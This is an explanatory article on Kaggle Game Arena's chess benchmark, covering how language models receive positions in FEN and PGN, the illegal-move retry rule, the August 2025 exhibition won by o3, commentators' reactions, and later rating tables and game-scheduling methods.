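# Kaggle Game Arena and Its 2025 Chess Exhibition

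## What Game Arena is and how a model plays chess in it

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where general-purpose AI models play games against one another and are ranked by the results. Kaggle and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, launched it on 4 August 2025 with chess as the first game. From 5 to 7 August, eight models played a chess knockout for an online audience ("the exhibition" from here on). Google added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf in February 2026 (Google, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). By November 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) was reporting results from ten games.

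Kaggle is a website for data science and machine learning where people share datasets and code and enter competitions with public leaderboards. It was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017, according to Virtualization Review's *Google's Kaggle Game Arena* (2025). It has recently become a general host for tests of AI models. In *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, Aaron and Risdal (2026) opened the site to tests that its users design.

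*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the project's technical report of September 2026, gives the fullest account of the arena's origin in an appendix. It traces the idea to a discussion between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Minmin Chen, Ya Xu, Kate Olszewska and Nate Keating. Google DeepMind, Kaggle and the Google Cloud Office of the CTO then developed it. John Schultz and Justin Chiu built the tournament system for chess and poker and connected it to OpenSpiel, a software framework for research on games. Bovard Doerschuk-Tiberi and six colleagues built the Kaggle side, and the Cloud group made the arena's version of Werewolf.

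All three groups belong to Google, which also has models in the competition. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists eight entrants for the exhibition, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are Google's. As a safeguard, Google has published the code that runs the games, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the game records, so an outsider can replay a game and check that the software applied the same rules to both sides.

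### Language models and chess engines

A benchmark is a standard task, or set of tasks, that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Most benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots, which learn mainly from text, are lists of questions with known answers. A list no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the maximum, a problem called saturation. Another problem is contamination, where the questions or answers appear in a model's training data and a high score may reflect memory. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the arena, gives both problems as reasons for turning to games, where a stronger opponent makes the test harder.

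Chess engines have played better than any human for many years, but they work quite differently from LLMs. Stockfish, the best known engine, stores the board as data and uses it to generate the legal moves. It then follows the possible replies many moves deep, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best one. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, but it too had the rules of chess in its code and searched through future positions before it moved. Barring a bug, neither program can make an illegal move, because each chooses from a list of legal ones.

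An LLM generates text one fragment at a time. In the arena, it receives a text description of the game and must write its move as text. It has no board, so any representation it has of the position must come from the notation. It generates a move the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process restricts it to legal moves. A model may lose track of a bishop on move 30 even if its training data included a great many chess games.

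Google said at launch that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". The arena's chess results only compare general-purpose models with one another, at a game none of them was built specifically to play. A model could therefore rank first and still play chess that a strong club player would find weak.

### One move, step by step

A model plays through the harness, the software that shows it the position, reads its reply and enforces the rules. Each turn, the harness sends the model a short prompt with the current position, the moves so far and the colour the model is playing. The prompt ends with instructions to play the strongest move, make sure it is legal, reason step by step, and finish with the words "Final Answer:" and the move.

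Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print an example from the end of a game in which White has only a king left. The position reaches the model in this form:

`8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54`

This is Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a standard way of writing a whole chess position on one line. Chess players name the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8, counting from White's side. FEN starts at row 8 and works down, with a slash between rows. A lowercase letter stands for a black piece and a capital for a white one. A digit counts empty squares, so each 8 is an empty row. The fourth group, `1p3r2`, is row 5: one empty square, a black pawn on b5, three empty squares, a black rook on f5 and two more empty squares. Row 3, `5k1K`, has the black king on f3 and the white king on h3.

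The rest of the line gives details that a picture of the board wouldn't show. The `b` means it is Black's turn. The first dash means neither side can still castle, and the second means no pawn can be captured en passant. The 7 is the number of moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move, which matters because a player can claim a draw after fifty full moves without either. The 54 is the number of the current full move.

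The moves so far follow in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual format for recording games. In the example, the list begins `1. e4 c5` and ends `53. Kh4 Rf5 54. Kh3`. Each move is written in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which the model must also use in its answer. A capital letter names the piece (K for king, R for rook, N for knight), a pawn move has no letter, and the destination square comes last. An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks check, and a hash sign marks checkmate. Sometimes an extra letter is needed to show which piece moved. Black's eighteenth move was `Rfe8+`, with an f, because both black rooks could have gone to e8.

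Black can checkmate here by moving the rook from f5 to h5. The rook then attacks the whole h column and the black king covers g2, g3 and g4, so the white king has nowhere to go. A model that finds this move writes out its reasoning and ends with `Rh5#`. The harness accepts small notation errors such as a missing hash sign, so `Rh5` is enough. `Kg3` also looks like a chess move, but it is illegal because it would put the black king next to the white one. To avoid it, a model has to work out where the white king is from characters such as `5k1K`.

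If the move is legal, the game software updates the position and the opponent's turn begins. The software also saves a snapshot of each turn with any explanation the model gave, and the replay viewer can show that explanation beside the board.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran their models through the companies' public interfaces at default settings, without tools, retrieval or extra training for the task. A model therefore cannot call Stockfish, look the position up or run code to keep track of the pieces. The harness also does not provide a list of legal moves.

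### What happens after an illegal move

If a model's answer is illegal or the harness cannot read it, the harness adds one line telling the model that the move was not legal and that it should try again. The line doesn't give the reason, such as that moving a knight would expose the king behind it to attack. The model gets three retries (the project's papers call them "rethinks") for each move and loses the game if the fourth attempt also fails. Some of the weaker models use more than ten retries in a game.

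The penalty in chess is harsher than in the arena's other early games. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold, and in Werewolf, a model that keeps failing forfeits its turn. Chess has no neutral action because a player may not pass.

This rule has mattered much more for some models than for others. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the arena's chess competition to illegal moves. These losses count the same as losses by checkmate, so a weak model's score depends partly on whether it can keep track of the board at all, and only then on how well it chooses between moves.

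*LLM Chess* (2025), a benchmark with a different design, lets a model ask for a picture of the current board and a full list of legal moves before choosing one. This removes most of the bookkeeping and leaves the model mainly with the choice of move. Neither design is the correct one, but their results are not interchangeable, so a claim such as "model A is better at chess than model B" is incomplete unless it names the harness.

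In September 2026, Game Arena's operators moved eight models to an updated harness and ran their games again. According to Plomecka and colleagues, all eight gained between 21 and 101 Elo points in the ranking that combines the ten games. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.) For the fifteen models whose setup stayed the same, the changes ranged from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 19. The paper does not describe what changed in the harness, so it is unclear how much of the eight models' gain came from fewer illegal moves, or how much of it was in chess.

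### Why the prompt looks the way it does

Models receive both the FEN and the move list, even though the position can be reconstructed from the moves alone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that some models, particularly those available when the benchmark began, could not read FEN reliably but handled a list of moves well. They add that the history may help a model adapt to its opponent's style, even though the best move depends only on the position. That last claim is very nearly true, but a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and FEN does not record earlier positions as the move list does.

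In the prompt, the designers tell the model to play the strongest move. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably take the opening words, "Let's play chess", as an invitation to a friendly or entertaining game, and its results would be a poor measure of its strength. They also ask for step-by-step reasoning because this tends to produce better moves and leaves a written record for people to read. They otherwise kept the prompt as short and neutral as they could, so that differences in play would come from the models rather than the wording.

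### Which of these rules applied in August 2025

The technical report describes the arena as it stood in 2026, with models from that February, half a year after the exhibition. Kaggle announced the arena on 4 August 2025 in "Introducing Kaggle Game Arena" by Meg Risdal. A post on a small blog that month, TonTufTechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), calls the first benchmark "Chess Text Input", and the technical report still uses that name in its table of ratings, so the models very probably received the game as text from the start. The remark about early models and FEN suggests that the first prompts already contained both notations. The report gives no date for the three retries or for the decision to withhold the legal moves, so the exhibition's rules may have differed on those points.

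The time limit is the least certain detail. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues specify sixty minutes per action for poker but give no figure for chess, so the exhibition may not have used the same limit.

Features added later include a second form of the chess benchmark, "Chess Opening", in which each game starts from one of twenty popular openings. The designers introduced it after they saw the models repeatedly choose the Sicilian Defence.

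### The exhibition and the leaderboard

The arena has produced two kinds of chess result, and only one sets the official ranking. The exhibition was a single-elimination event for viewers. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. Eight models required seven matches, so the event could have at most 28 games, excluding tie-breaks. A model that lost in the first round played only one opponent. Google also noted that the exhibition games were a sample it had selected from the matches.

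Google planned to base the leaderboard on a round-robin, in which every model plays every other. It promised more than a hundred matches for each pair and said it would publish the ranking after the exhibition. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the plan implied at least 2,800 matches, about a hundred times as many games as the public could watch. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later settled on 40 games per pair, with each model playing White in half of them. Like the launch post, they use brackets to communicate with the public and base the analysis on the round-robin.

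The round-robin has since changed. In the system Plomecka and colleagues describe, a pair of chess models plays at most 40 games, and the software schedules fewer once the results show with enough confidence which model is stronger. The current ranking therefore comes from a partial schedule, in which most games are between pairs whose relative strength is hard to determine.

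## The August 2025 exhibition: the games and the commentary

Eight models from six companies played in the exhibition. OpenAI entered o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and Google entered Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4, and Elon Musk's xAI had Grok 4. The other two models, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, were Chinese.

Kaggle seeded the models using its own preliminary tests. According to the official Chess.com discussion thread, *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament* (Wind, 2025), the top-ranked models met lower-ranked ones first, and the two highest seeds could not meet before the final. This made a lopsided first round likely.

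### The format

Published accounts disagree on how many points a model needed to win a match. Wind describes a best-of-four match in which a win is worth one point, a draw is worth half, and the first model to reach two points advances. But Wind also describes a tie-break at 2–2, a score that could hardly ever occur if the match stopped when a model reached two points. Take Take Take, the chess app that broadcast the final, gives the threshold as 2.5 points. This is almost certainly correct, because 2.5 is the lowest score that guarantees a win over four games.

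Neither version explains the 4–0 scores, since a model that wins its first three games has already advanced. The organisers evidently had the models play all four games anyway. Before the fourth game of the final, with Grok 4 down 0–3, Magnus Carlsen said on air that it was like children's tournaments, where "you always play them out" (quoted in Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen grills Elon Musk's Grok 4 as OpenAI’s o3 crushes it*, 2025). So 2.5 points decided who advanced, and any remaining games affected only the score.

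A 2–2 tie led to one sudden-death game, known in chess as "armageddon", in which a draw was enough for Black to advance. This rule compensates for White's advantage of moving first.

Pinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that the limit of four attempts per move already applied at the exhibition. The models had no per-move clock. The organisers showed sped-up replays to fit a match into a two-hour broadcast, so viewers could not tell how long a model had taken to move.

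The games on screen were the sample that Google had selected, and Wind adds that the selection was random.

### Results by round

| Round | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinals, 5 August | o3 v Kimi K2 | 4–0 |
| | o4-mini v DeepSeek R1 | 4–0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro v Claude Opus 4 | 4–0 |
| | Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4–0 |
| Semifinals, 6 August | o3 v o4-mini | 4–0 |
| | Grok 4 v Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–2, after a tie-break |
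| Third place, 7 August | Gemini 2.5 Pro v o4-mini | 3.5–0.5 |
| Final, 7 August | o3 v Grok 4 | 4–0 |

With the third-place match, the event came to eight matches and 33 games, including the tie-break.

Kimi K2 lost all four of its games on illegal moves, and none lasted more than eight moves. Pinhata, who covered the event for Chess.com, read the model's explanations of its moves and found two kinds of error. In some games, Kimi K2 described correctly where the pieces stood but then moved one illegally. In others it got the position wrong, and in game two it was mistaken about where several pieces stood. It played well until the game left opening theory, the well-known first moves that players learn from books.

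The match between DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini went similarly but lasted longer. Pinhata writes that strong players could have made the first few moves of each game, but that both models then began to blunder. o4-mini managed two checkmates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win over Claude Opus 4 was the only quarterfinal with more checkmates than forfeits, so at most eight of the sixteen first-round games ended in checkmate.

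Grok 4 made the best impression of the day. Its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave away several pieces, but Pinhata thought Grok was deliberately looking for and taking undefended pieces, which he had not seen the other models do.

o3 then beat o4-mini without dropping a game. Grok 4 had a much harder time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* gives the score as 3–2 after an armageddon game. A fuller account comes from Sportsermon's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament Semifinals Recap*, a weaker source that calls the models "chess engines". In that account, Gemini took an early lead, Grok fought back, and Gemini lost its queen in the endgame of the tie-break. Grok's place in the final thus came down to a single game.

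Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5, with three wins and a draw, according to Chess.com's report of the last day, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The four games of the final lasted 35, 30, 28 and 54 moves, according to *ChatGPT defeats Grok 4 to win chess tournament for AI* (Xuan Binh, 2025). o3 won all twelve of its games in the event.

Xuan Binh also reports Chess.com's accuracy scores for the final, which measure how close a player's moves come to those an engine would choose. o3 scored 90.8% and Grok scored 80.2%. These scores can overstate a player's strength, because good moves are easier to find against an opponent who keeps losing pieces. o3's average for the whole event was above 91%, but four of its twelve games ended within eight moves when Kimi K2 forfeited, leaving o3 few chances to make mistakes.

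### Three mistakes explained

Chess players count material in points: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. The king has no point value because losing it ends the game.

Grok's clearest blunder came in the longest game of the final. Luke McShane printed the game's decisive moves in *LLM Chess*, a Spectator column unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. o3 had White, and for ten moves the two models followed a heavily analysed line of the Sicilian Defence. On move 11, o3 advanced a pawn from e4 to e5. This opened a long diagonal with o3's queen on it, and Grok immediately attacked the queen by putting a bishop on b7. Moving the queen would probably have cost o3 the rook behind it, so o3 guarded the queen with a bishop instead. Grok took the queen anyway and o3 took the bishop, which left o3 six points behind because a queen is worth nine points and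 a bishop three.

Four moves later, Grok gave the advantage back. A white pawn had captured on d6, checking Grok's king on e7 and attacking its queen on c7. Grok took the pawn with its queen (`16...Qxd6`), which ended the check but allowed o3's knight to jump from d4 to f5. There the knight attacked the king and queen at the same time, a double attack called a fork. Grok had to move its king out of check, and o3 took the queen. Capturing the pawn with the king would have avoided this fork.

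The two sides then had equal material. After a few more exchanges, each had one rook and o3 was a pawn ahead, but o3 took until move 54 to win. Xuan Binh writes that all four games of the final ended in checkmate, while McShane, who had a record of the moves, says that Grok resigned this one.

Claude Opus 4's mistake in its first game against Gemini 2.5 Pro is less obvious to a beginner. Both models played well for nine moves, and then Claude, playing Black, advanced a pawn two squares to g5. The pawns in front of a king protect it from attack and, unlike other pieces, they can't move back. Pinhata calls the move hasty because it lost a pawn and broke up the king's shelter. Gemini soon won.

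In the fourth game of that match, Gemini had two queens and led by 32 points of material (a full set of pieces at the start of a game is worth 39). It still left pieces where Claude could take them without losing anything in return before it gave checkmate. The lead was so large that these errors did not affect the result, so the 4–0 score does not reflect them. Pinhata was unsure how much of the win was due to Gemini's strength and how much to Claude's poor play.

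### The commentators

Chess.com, Take Take Take and the three best-known commentators were all partners in the launch, so none of them was independent of the event. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* describes the commentators' roles. Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster, commented live each day on his Twitch channel. Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster) known online as GothamChess, made a daily recap for YouTube. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player and a former world champion, was to close the event with a recap for Take Take Take. In the end, he commented on the final as it was shown, with the British grandmaster David Howell.

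Carlsen's best-known remarks come from that broadcast, not from Chess.com. Watching Grok lose its queen in game two, he compared it to the club player who has "learned theory and literally nothing else" and then makes the worst blunders. Firstpost prints the remark at length, and TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* gives a tidier version. Carlsen also said that Grok made "chess-related moves" at the wrong time and in odd sequences. He was kinder about o3, calling it "fairly ruthless" at turning an advantage into a win and saying that it looked like a chess player.

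The broadcast showed the models' written reasoning, and Carlsen made fun of that too. At the start of one game, o3 considered half a dozen replies before settling on a modest pawn move, while Grok seemed to move with hardly any thought. When Carlsen described the contrast, Howell replied that these were the two types of chess player.

Nakamura said of the final that "Grok made so many mistakes in these games, but OpenAI did not" (BBC, *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*). TechRadar also says that o3 didn't blunder pieces. This is fair as a comparison of the two models but not literally true, since o3 gave away its queen on move 12 of the longest game. Nakamura may have been speaking before that game, which comes last in Xuan Binh's list.

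Nakamura also said that Grok seemed nervous, according to Xuan Binh. The arena's standard prompt does not include the round or the score, so if the exhibition's prompt was similar, it would not have indicated that Grok was playing in a final. A stronger opponent or chance would explain the change in Grok's play better than nerves.

Expert viewers' most useful comments were about the kinds of mistake the models made. After the first day, Pinhata listed three weaknesses: seeing the whole board, understanding how the pieces affect one another, and finding legal moves, with the first two often causing the third. A player who reads the moves beside the model's explanation can often tell these weaknesses apart, which is impossible from a table of results. Pinhata, Carlsen and McShane all noticed a pattern of sound openings followed by sudden collapses. McShane suspects that the models were repeating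 openings from their training data, which would explain why nearly every game began with the Sicilian Defence. The pattern also appeared in a much larger set of games by newer models, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later assessed with Stockfish. Those games stayed roughly level early on and became lopsided in the middle.

The commentators were much worse at judging which model was best. After day one, Pinhata wrote that Grok did not share the other models' weaknesses. After the semifinal, Rozman titled a video "Grok solved chess. It is over", no doubt partly as a joke, and Chessdom replied in *Grok, “Let’s be real* that any chess expert would say it was far from over. A day later, in lines the BBC quotes, Pinhata called Grok's play "unrecognizable" and its earlier superiority an "illusion". Each opinion was reasonable given the games just played, but a few games are weak evidence for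 ranking two models.

The bracket also left the relative strength of some models unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro never played o3, and Kimi K2 played only o3. Grok finished second and Gemini third, although they were level after four games against each other. Viewers could see that Kimi K2 was struggling badly and that o3 was playing better than Grok in the final, but they had no good way to rank the models in between.

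### How strong were the models?

Demis Hassabis had warned on launch day that current models played games "not very well atm". During the final, Carlsen, whose own rating peaked at 2882, estimated the models' ratings at about 1200 for o3 and about 800 for Grok. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses to Sam Altman’s OpenAI in AI chess tournament* (2025) and TechRadar both report these figures. TechRadar describes 800 as slightly above a beginner and 1200 as the middle of the range for hobby players.

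He made these estimates on air, based on the games he was watching. Grok lost all four of its games heavily, and he might well have rated it higher after its quarterfinal. Neither report says whether he meant official or online ratings, which can differ by a few hundred points at this level.

Other estimates were much higher. The Independent reports that when a user on X asked Grok for its rating, it answered 1600–1800. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s o3 Sweeps Grok 4 to Win Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition* attributes the same range to unnamed "analysts", alongside 1500–1700 for Gemini. The most likely explanation is that people repeated Grok's guess without saying where it came from. A chatbot's guess at its own rating is not a measurement, so this figure deserves no weight.

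Xuan Binh suggests that people with online ratings of 2000 or lower might struggle against o3, especially in fast games. This is hard to reconcile with the final, where o3 lost its queen to a simple attack by a bishop. The broadcast hid how long the models took to move, so it doesn't support the claim about fast games.

Of the estimates in circulation, only Kaggle's rested on a large number of games. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) lists Kaggle's ratings as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok. These differ from Carlsen's estimates mainly in rating both models far higher, while the gap between the models is fairly similar. Carlsen's gap of 400 points implies that o3 would score about 91% against Grok, and Kaggle's gap of 291 implies about 84%.

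Eight chess engines rated from 3576 to 3731 were playing a separate tournament during the same days. Xuan Binh notes that it received less attention.

### Musk's reply and the press

Musk wrote on X that Grok's chess ability was a "side effect" and that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess". The BBC dates the post to before the final and takes it to be about Grok's earlier success, and Pinhata's report of the first day mentions an exchange on X in which Musk was dismissive of chess. He was therefore playing down a win, although in reports of the final the remark can read like an excuse for losing. Nobody outside xAI can check how much effort the company put in, and the remark doesn't set Grok apart from the other entrants, since none of them was built for chess.

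News coverage treated the final largely as a contest between Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The two men co-founded OpenAI, but Musk later left and started xAI as a rival. They had since fallen out in public, and Altman had called Musk a "bully" after Musk tried to buy OpenAI. The Independent put both names in its headline, the BBC wrote that the match fuelled a rivalry, and TechRadar described it as "a kind of proxy battle" that gave OpenAI a public relations win. This framing gave little attention to Google, which owned the platform and whose Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than any other model to knocking out Grok. It also treated o3 as OpenAI's representative, although by Xuan Binh's account OpenAI had announced its newer model, GPT-5, about an hour before the final.

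The blunders led TechRadar to ask what a model that throws away its queen might do with a legal document or a travel booking. But BGR's *Grok Just Lost An AI Chess Tournament To OpenAI* asked why anyone should care and called Musk's "side effect" remark "spot-on", arguing that being good at chess is not what these models are for. Mats André Kristiansen, the head of Take Take Take, told The Independent that what mattered was learning how such products "think and reason".

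## What thousands of recorded chess games show

Kaggle's round-robins provide the comparisons missing from the exhibition's bracket. The resulting rankings depend on a statistical method and on the number of games in each comparison.

### How results become ratings

Game Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assigns each player a strength, expressed as a positive number. The probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, A should win three games out of four. If B is also twice as strong as C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat C in six games out of seven. The ratings can therefore compare two models that never met in a tournament bracket.

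The software estimates the players' strengths by starting with every player equal, then adjusting the estimates repeatedly until each player's predicted total score matches its actual total. A draw counts as half a win.

The resulting strengths vary enormously. In November 2026, the strongest chess model in the arena was about 13,000 times as strong as the weakest by this measure. The Elo scale makes such numbers easier to read by giving 400 points to every tenfold difference in strength. If one player leads another by d points, then:

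`expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))`

Equal players each expect 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%.

Only the gaps between ratings matter in this formula, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. The arena's operators chose to set the weakest model on the list at zero. That model changes from one release to the next, so ratings from different lists can't be compared directly. For example, o3's rating fell from 1009 in early 2026 to 931 that November, mostly because the model at the bottom had changed. It was 288 points behind Gemini 3 Flash on the first list and 284 behind on the second.

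### What a 4–0 final could establish

The early-2026 ratings from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, 1009 for o3 and 773 for Grok 4, indicate how surprising the exhibition final was. A 236-point lead gives o3 an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.59)), or about 0.80 per game.

If no games were drawn, o3 would win four in a row with a probability of 0.80⁴, or about 40%. A 3–1 win would be about as likely, and about one match in six would end 2–2. Draws would make a sweep somewhat less likely, because part of the expected score would come from half points.

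If the two models had been equally strong, o3 would have had a 1 in 16 chance of sweeping the match. The 4–0 score is about six times as likely under the later ratings as it is between equals. That is decent evidence that o3 was the better player, but it falls short of the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. The score is much stronger evidence against Grok being clearly better, because o3 would have swept fewer than 1 match in 500 if Grok had held the 236-point lead instead.

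The final shows very little about how much stronger o3 was. A sweep is unsurprising if o3 was 200 points stronger, and even less surprising if it was 800. The calculation also treats the four games as independent, but nearly every exhibition game began with the same opening, so the later games may have added less information than the first.

### The first leaderboards

Kaggle published its first chess leaderboard after the exhibition. In a statement quoted by Chessdom, the organisers say the models played "40+ matches per pairing". That makes at least 1,120 matches in total, far fewer than Google had promised. The 291-point gap between o3 and Grok on that leaderboard is somewhat larger than the later gap of 236, but well within the uncertainty of such estimates.

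By February 2026, o3 and Grok 4 were the only exhibition entrants still among the eleven models that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested. The eleven models formed 55 pairs and played 2,200 games in all.

| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217 to 1428 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205 to 1405 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928 to 1107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849 to 1018 |
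| Grok 4 | 773 | 701 to 868 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556 to 725 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425 to 603 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163 to 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124 to 277 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50 to 211 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed |

The software computes the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of games at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. DeepSeek's rating is fixed at zero, so uncertainty about its strength probably widens the intervals of the other ten models.

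The intervals for o3 and Grok 4 do not overlap, so the larger set of games confirms the order of the exhibition final. The order of the top two models is less certain. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by 28 points, which gives it an expected score of only 54%, and their intervals are nearly the same.

o3 won all twelve of its exhibition games, but half a year later it had an expected score of about 14% against Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Google also reported a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation that played in the exhibition.

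### Where the games were decided

A rating doesn't indicate where in a game the weaker model went wrong. In their Stockfish analysis, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues converted the engine's evaluations into estimated chances of winning. Because games differ in length, the researchers measured progress through each game as a share of its total length, then averaged the resulting win-chance curves for each model.

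After the curves separate in the middlegame, Gemini 3 Pro's winning chances rise toward certainty against every opponent except Gemini 3 Flash, where they stay near even and fluctuate more. The winning chances of DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models fall steadily.

The level openings are only weak evidence that the models had memorised them. Every game starts from a balanced position, and a small early mistake may take many moves to become decisive, so the curves would start close together even if no model had memorised anything. The retries are better evidence because an illegal move is immediately an error.

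The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 typically stayed well below one. o3 and the two Grok models needed roughly 0.5 to 1.7, depending on the opponent. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. A common failure was to leave the king in check, a position in which most otherwise legal moves are not allowed.

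Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents. The cause probably runs in both directions, because a model that loses track of the board gets into bad positions, and a strong opponent creates positions with more checks and threats to track.

o3 attempted more illegal moves than GPT-5.2 but still had a higher rating, so legality and strength are not perfectly correlated. Above a certain level of reliability, the choice between legal moves seems to matter more.

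### The table of November 2026

Plomecka and colleagues rated 39 models in November 2026, using 8,838 chess games. These are some of the rows, with the average cost of a move in US cents:

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Cost per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608 to 1687 | 16.0¢ |
| 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422 to 1496 | 4.2¢ |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400 to 1467 | 30.7¢ |
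| 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1399 | 1352 to 1438 | 1.2¢ |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1275 to 1352 | 7.3¢ |
| 12 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1215 | 1172 to 1251 | 2.5¢ |
| 17 | o3 | 931 | 880 to 970 | 15.4¢ |
| 19 | Grok 4.7 | 844 | 792 to 882 | 17.2¢ |
| 39 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | −111 to 78 | 10.3¢ |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-place model by 188 points, which gives it an expected score of about 75% against that model, and their intervals are far apart. Google's models take six of the first seven places, and Grok 4 is not on the list.

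o3 had fallen to 17th, mostly because stronger models had arrived. It still ranked above several much newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. Its expected score against Gemini 4 Carbon was under 2%. The two never played each other, because the operators stopped scheduling games for o3 in early October, before Carbon joined. The prediction rests entirely on the results of other pairings, through the same reasoning that links A to C in the earlier example.

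Models that cost more or generated more text per move did not reliably play better. Gemini 3.7 Flash came fourth at just over a cent per move, while GPT-5.5 came ninth at 40 cents. Grok 4.7 generated the most tokens (the pieces of text LLMs produce), about 30,000 per move, but ranked below o3.

### How the scheduler decides which games to play

The number of games in a full round-robin grows quickly as models are added. Thirty-nine models form 741 pairs, and at 40 games per pair they would play 29,640 games. Many of those games would be unnecessary because it was already obvious which model was stronger. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had acknowledged this inefficiency as a weakness of their design, and Plomecka and colleagues describe the scheduler that replaced the round-robin.

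About every four minutes, the scheduler checks whether more games are needed. It refits the ratings and calculates, for each pair of models, the confidence that the higher-rated model is stronger. This depends on the estimated rating gap divided by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. A gap of 1.6 standard errors corresponds to 95% confidence, and a gap of 2.1 to 98%.

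At 95% or below, the pair keeps its full quota of games. Above that, the quota shrinks. Take a quota of 100 games and a confidence of 98%:

1. The confidence has covered 0.6 of the distance from 95% to 100%.
2. Cubing 0.6 gives 0.216, which is the share of the quota to remove.
3. The remaining 78.4% of the quota rounds down to 78 games.

The scheduler requests 18 more games if the pair has already played 60, and none if it has played 78 or more. Because of the cube, the quota falls slowly at first and then steeply, to 48 games at 99% confidence. In chess the quota starts at 20 games for each assignment of colours and falls to 15 at 98% confidence. The quota rises again if later results make the order less certain.

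The confidence figure uses the whole table of results, so two models can be ranked against each other largely from their games against other models. Across all ten games in the arena, pairs within 40 points played almost 96% of their quotas, while pairs at least 500 points apart played under 16%.

In chess, the scheduler ran 8,838 games, 69% fewer than the 28,440 needed to fill the quotas for the same pairs. At the companies' listed prices, the models' moves cost about $73,000 instead of $229,000. Across all ten games, the scheduler ran 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, and the cost was $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. The scheduler counted each match in the two team games four times, which inflates their savings, but the other eight games still saved about 62%.

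### How small a difference the games can detect

Skipping two-thirds of the games could distort the ranking, so Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played a complete round-robin of 6,120 games. They ran the scheduler on the recorded results 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games.

On average, the scheduler used 1,462 games and ranked 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Dividing the same number of games equally among the pairs got 97.9% right. The scheduler also found the same top five in every replay, while the equal division did so in only 54.5%. The scheduler's ratings were no closer to those of the full tournament, with a typical error of 36 points, against 34 for the equal division.

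Neither method could determine which model was best, because the top two were too close to separate even in the full tournament. They finished 6.7 points apart, with a confidence interval from −62 to +67, so either could be better by about 60 points. A 6.7-point lead means an expected score of 51%, and a 60-point lead means about 59%. In 77.5% of the replays, the scheduler ranked the full tournament's second-placed model first.

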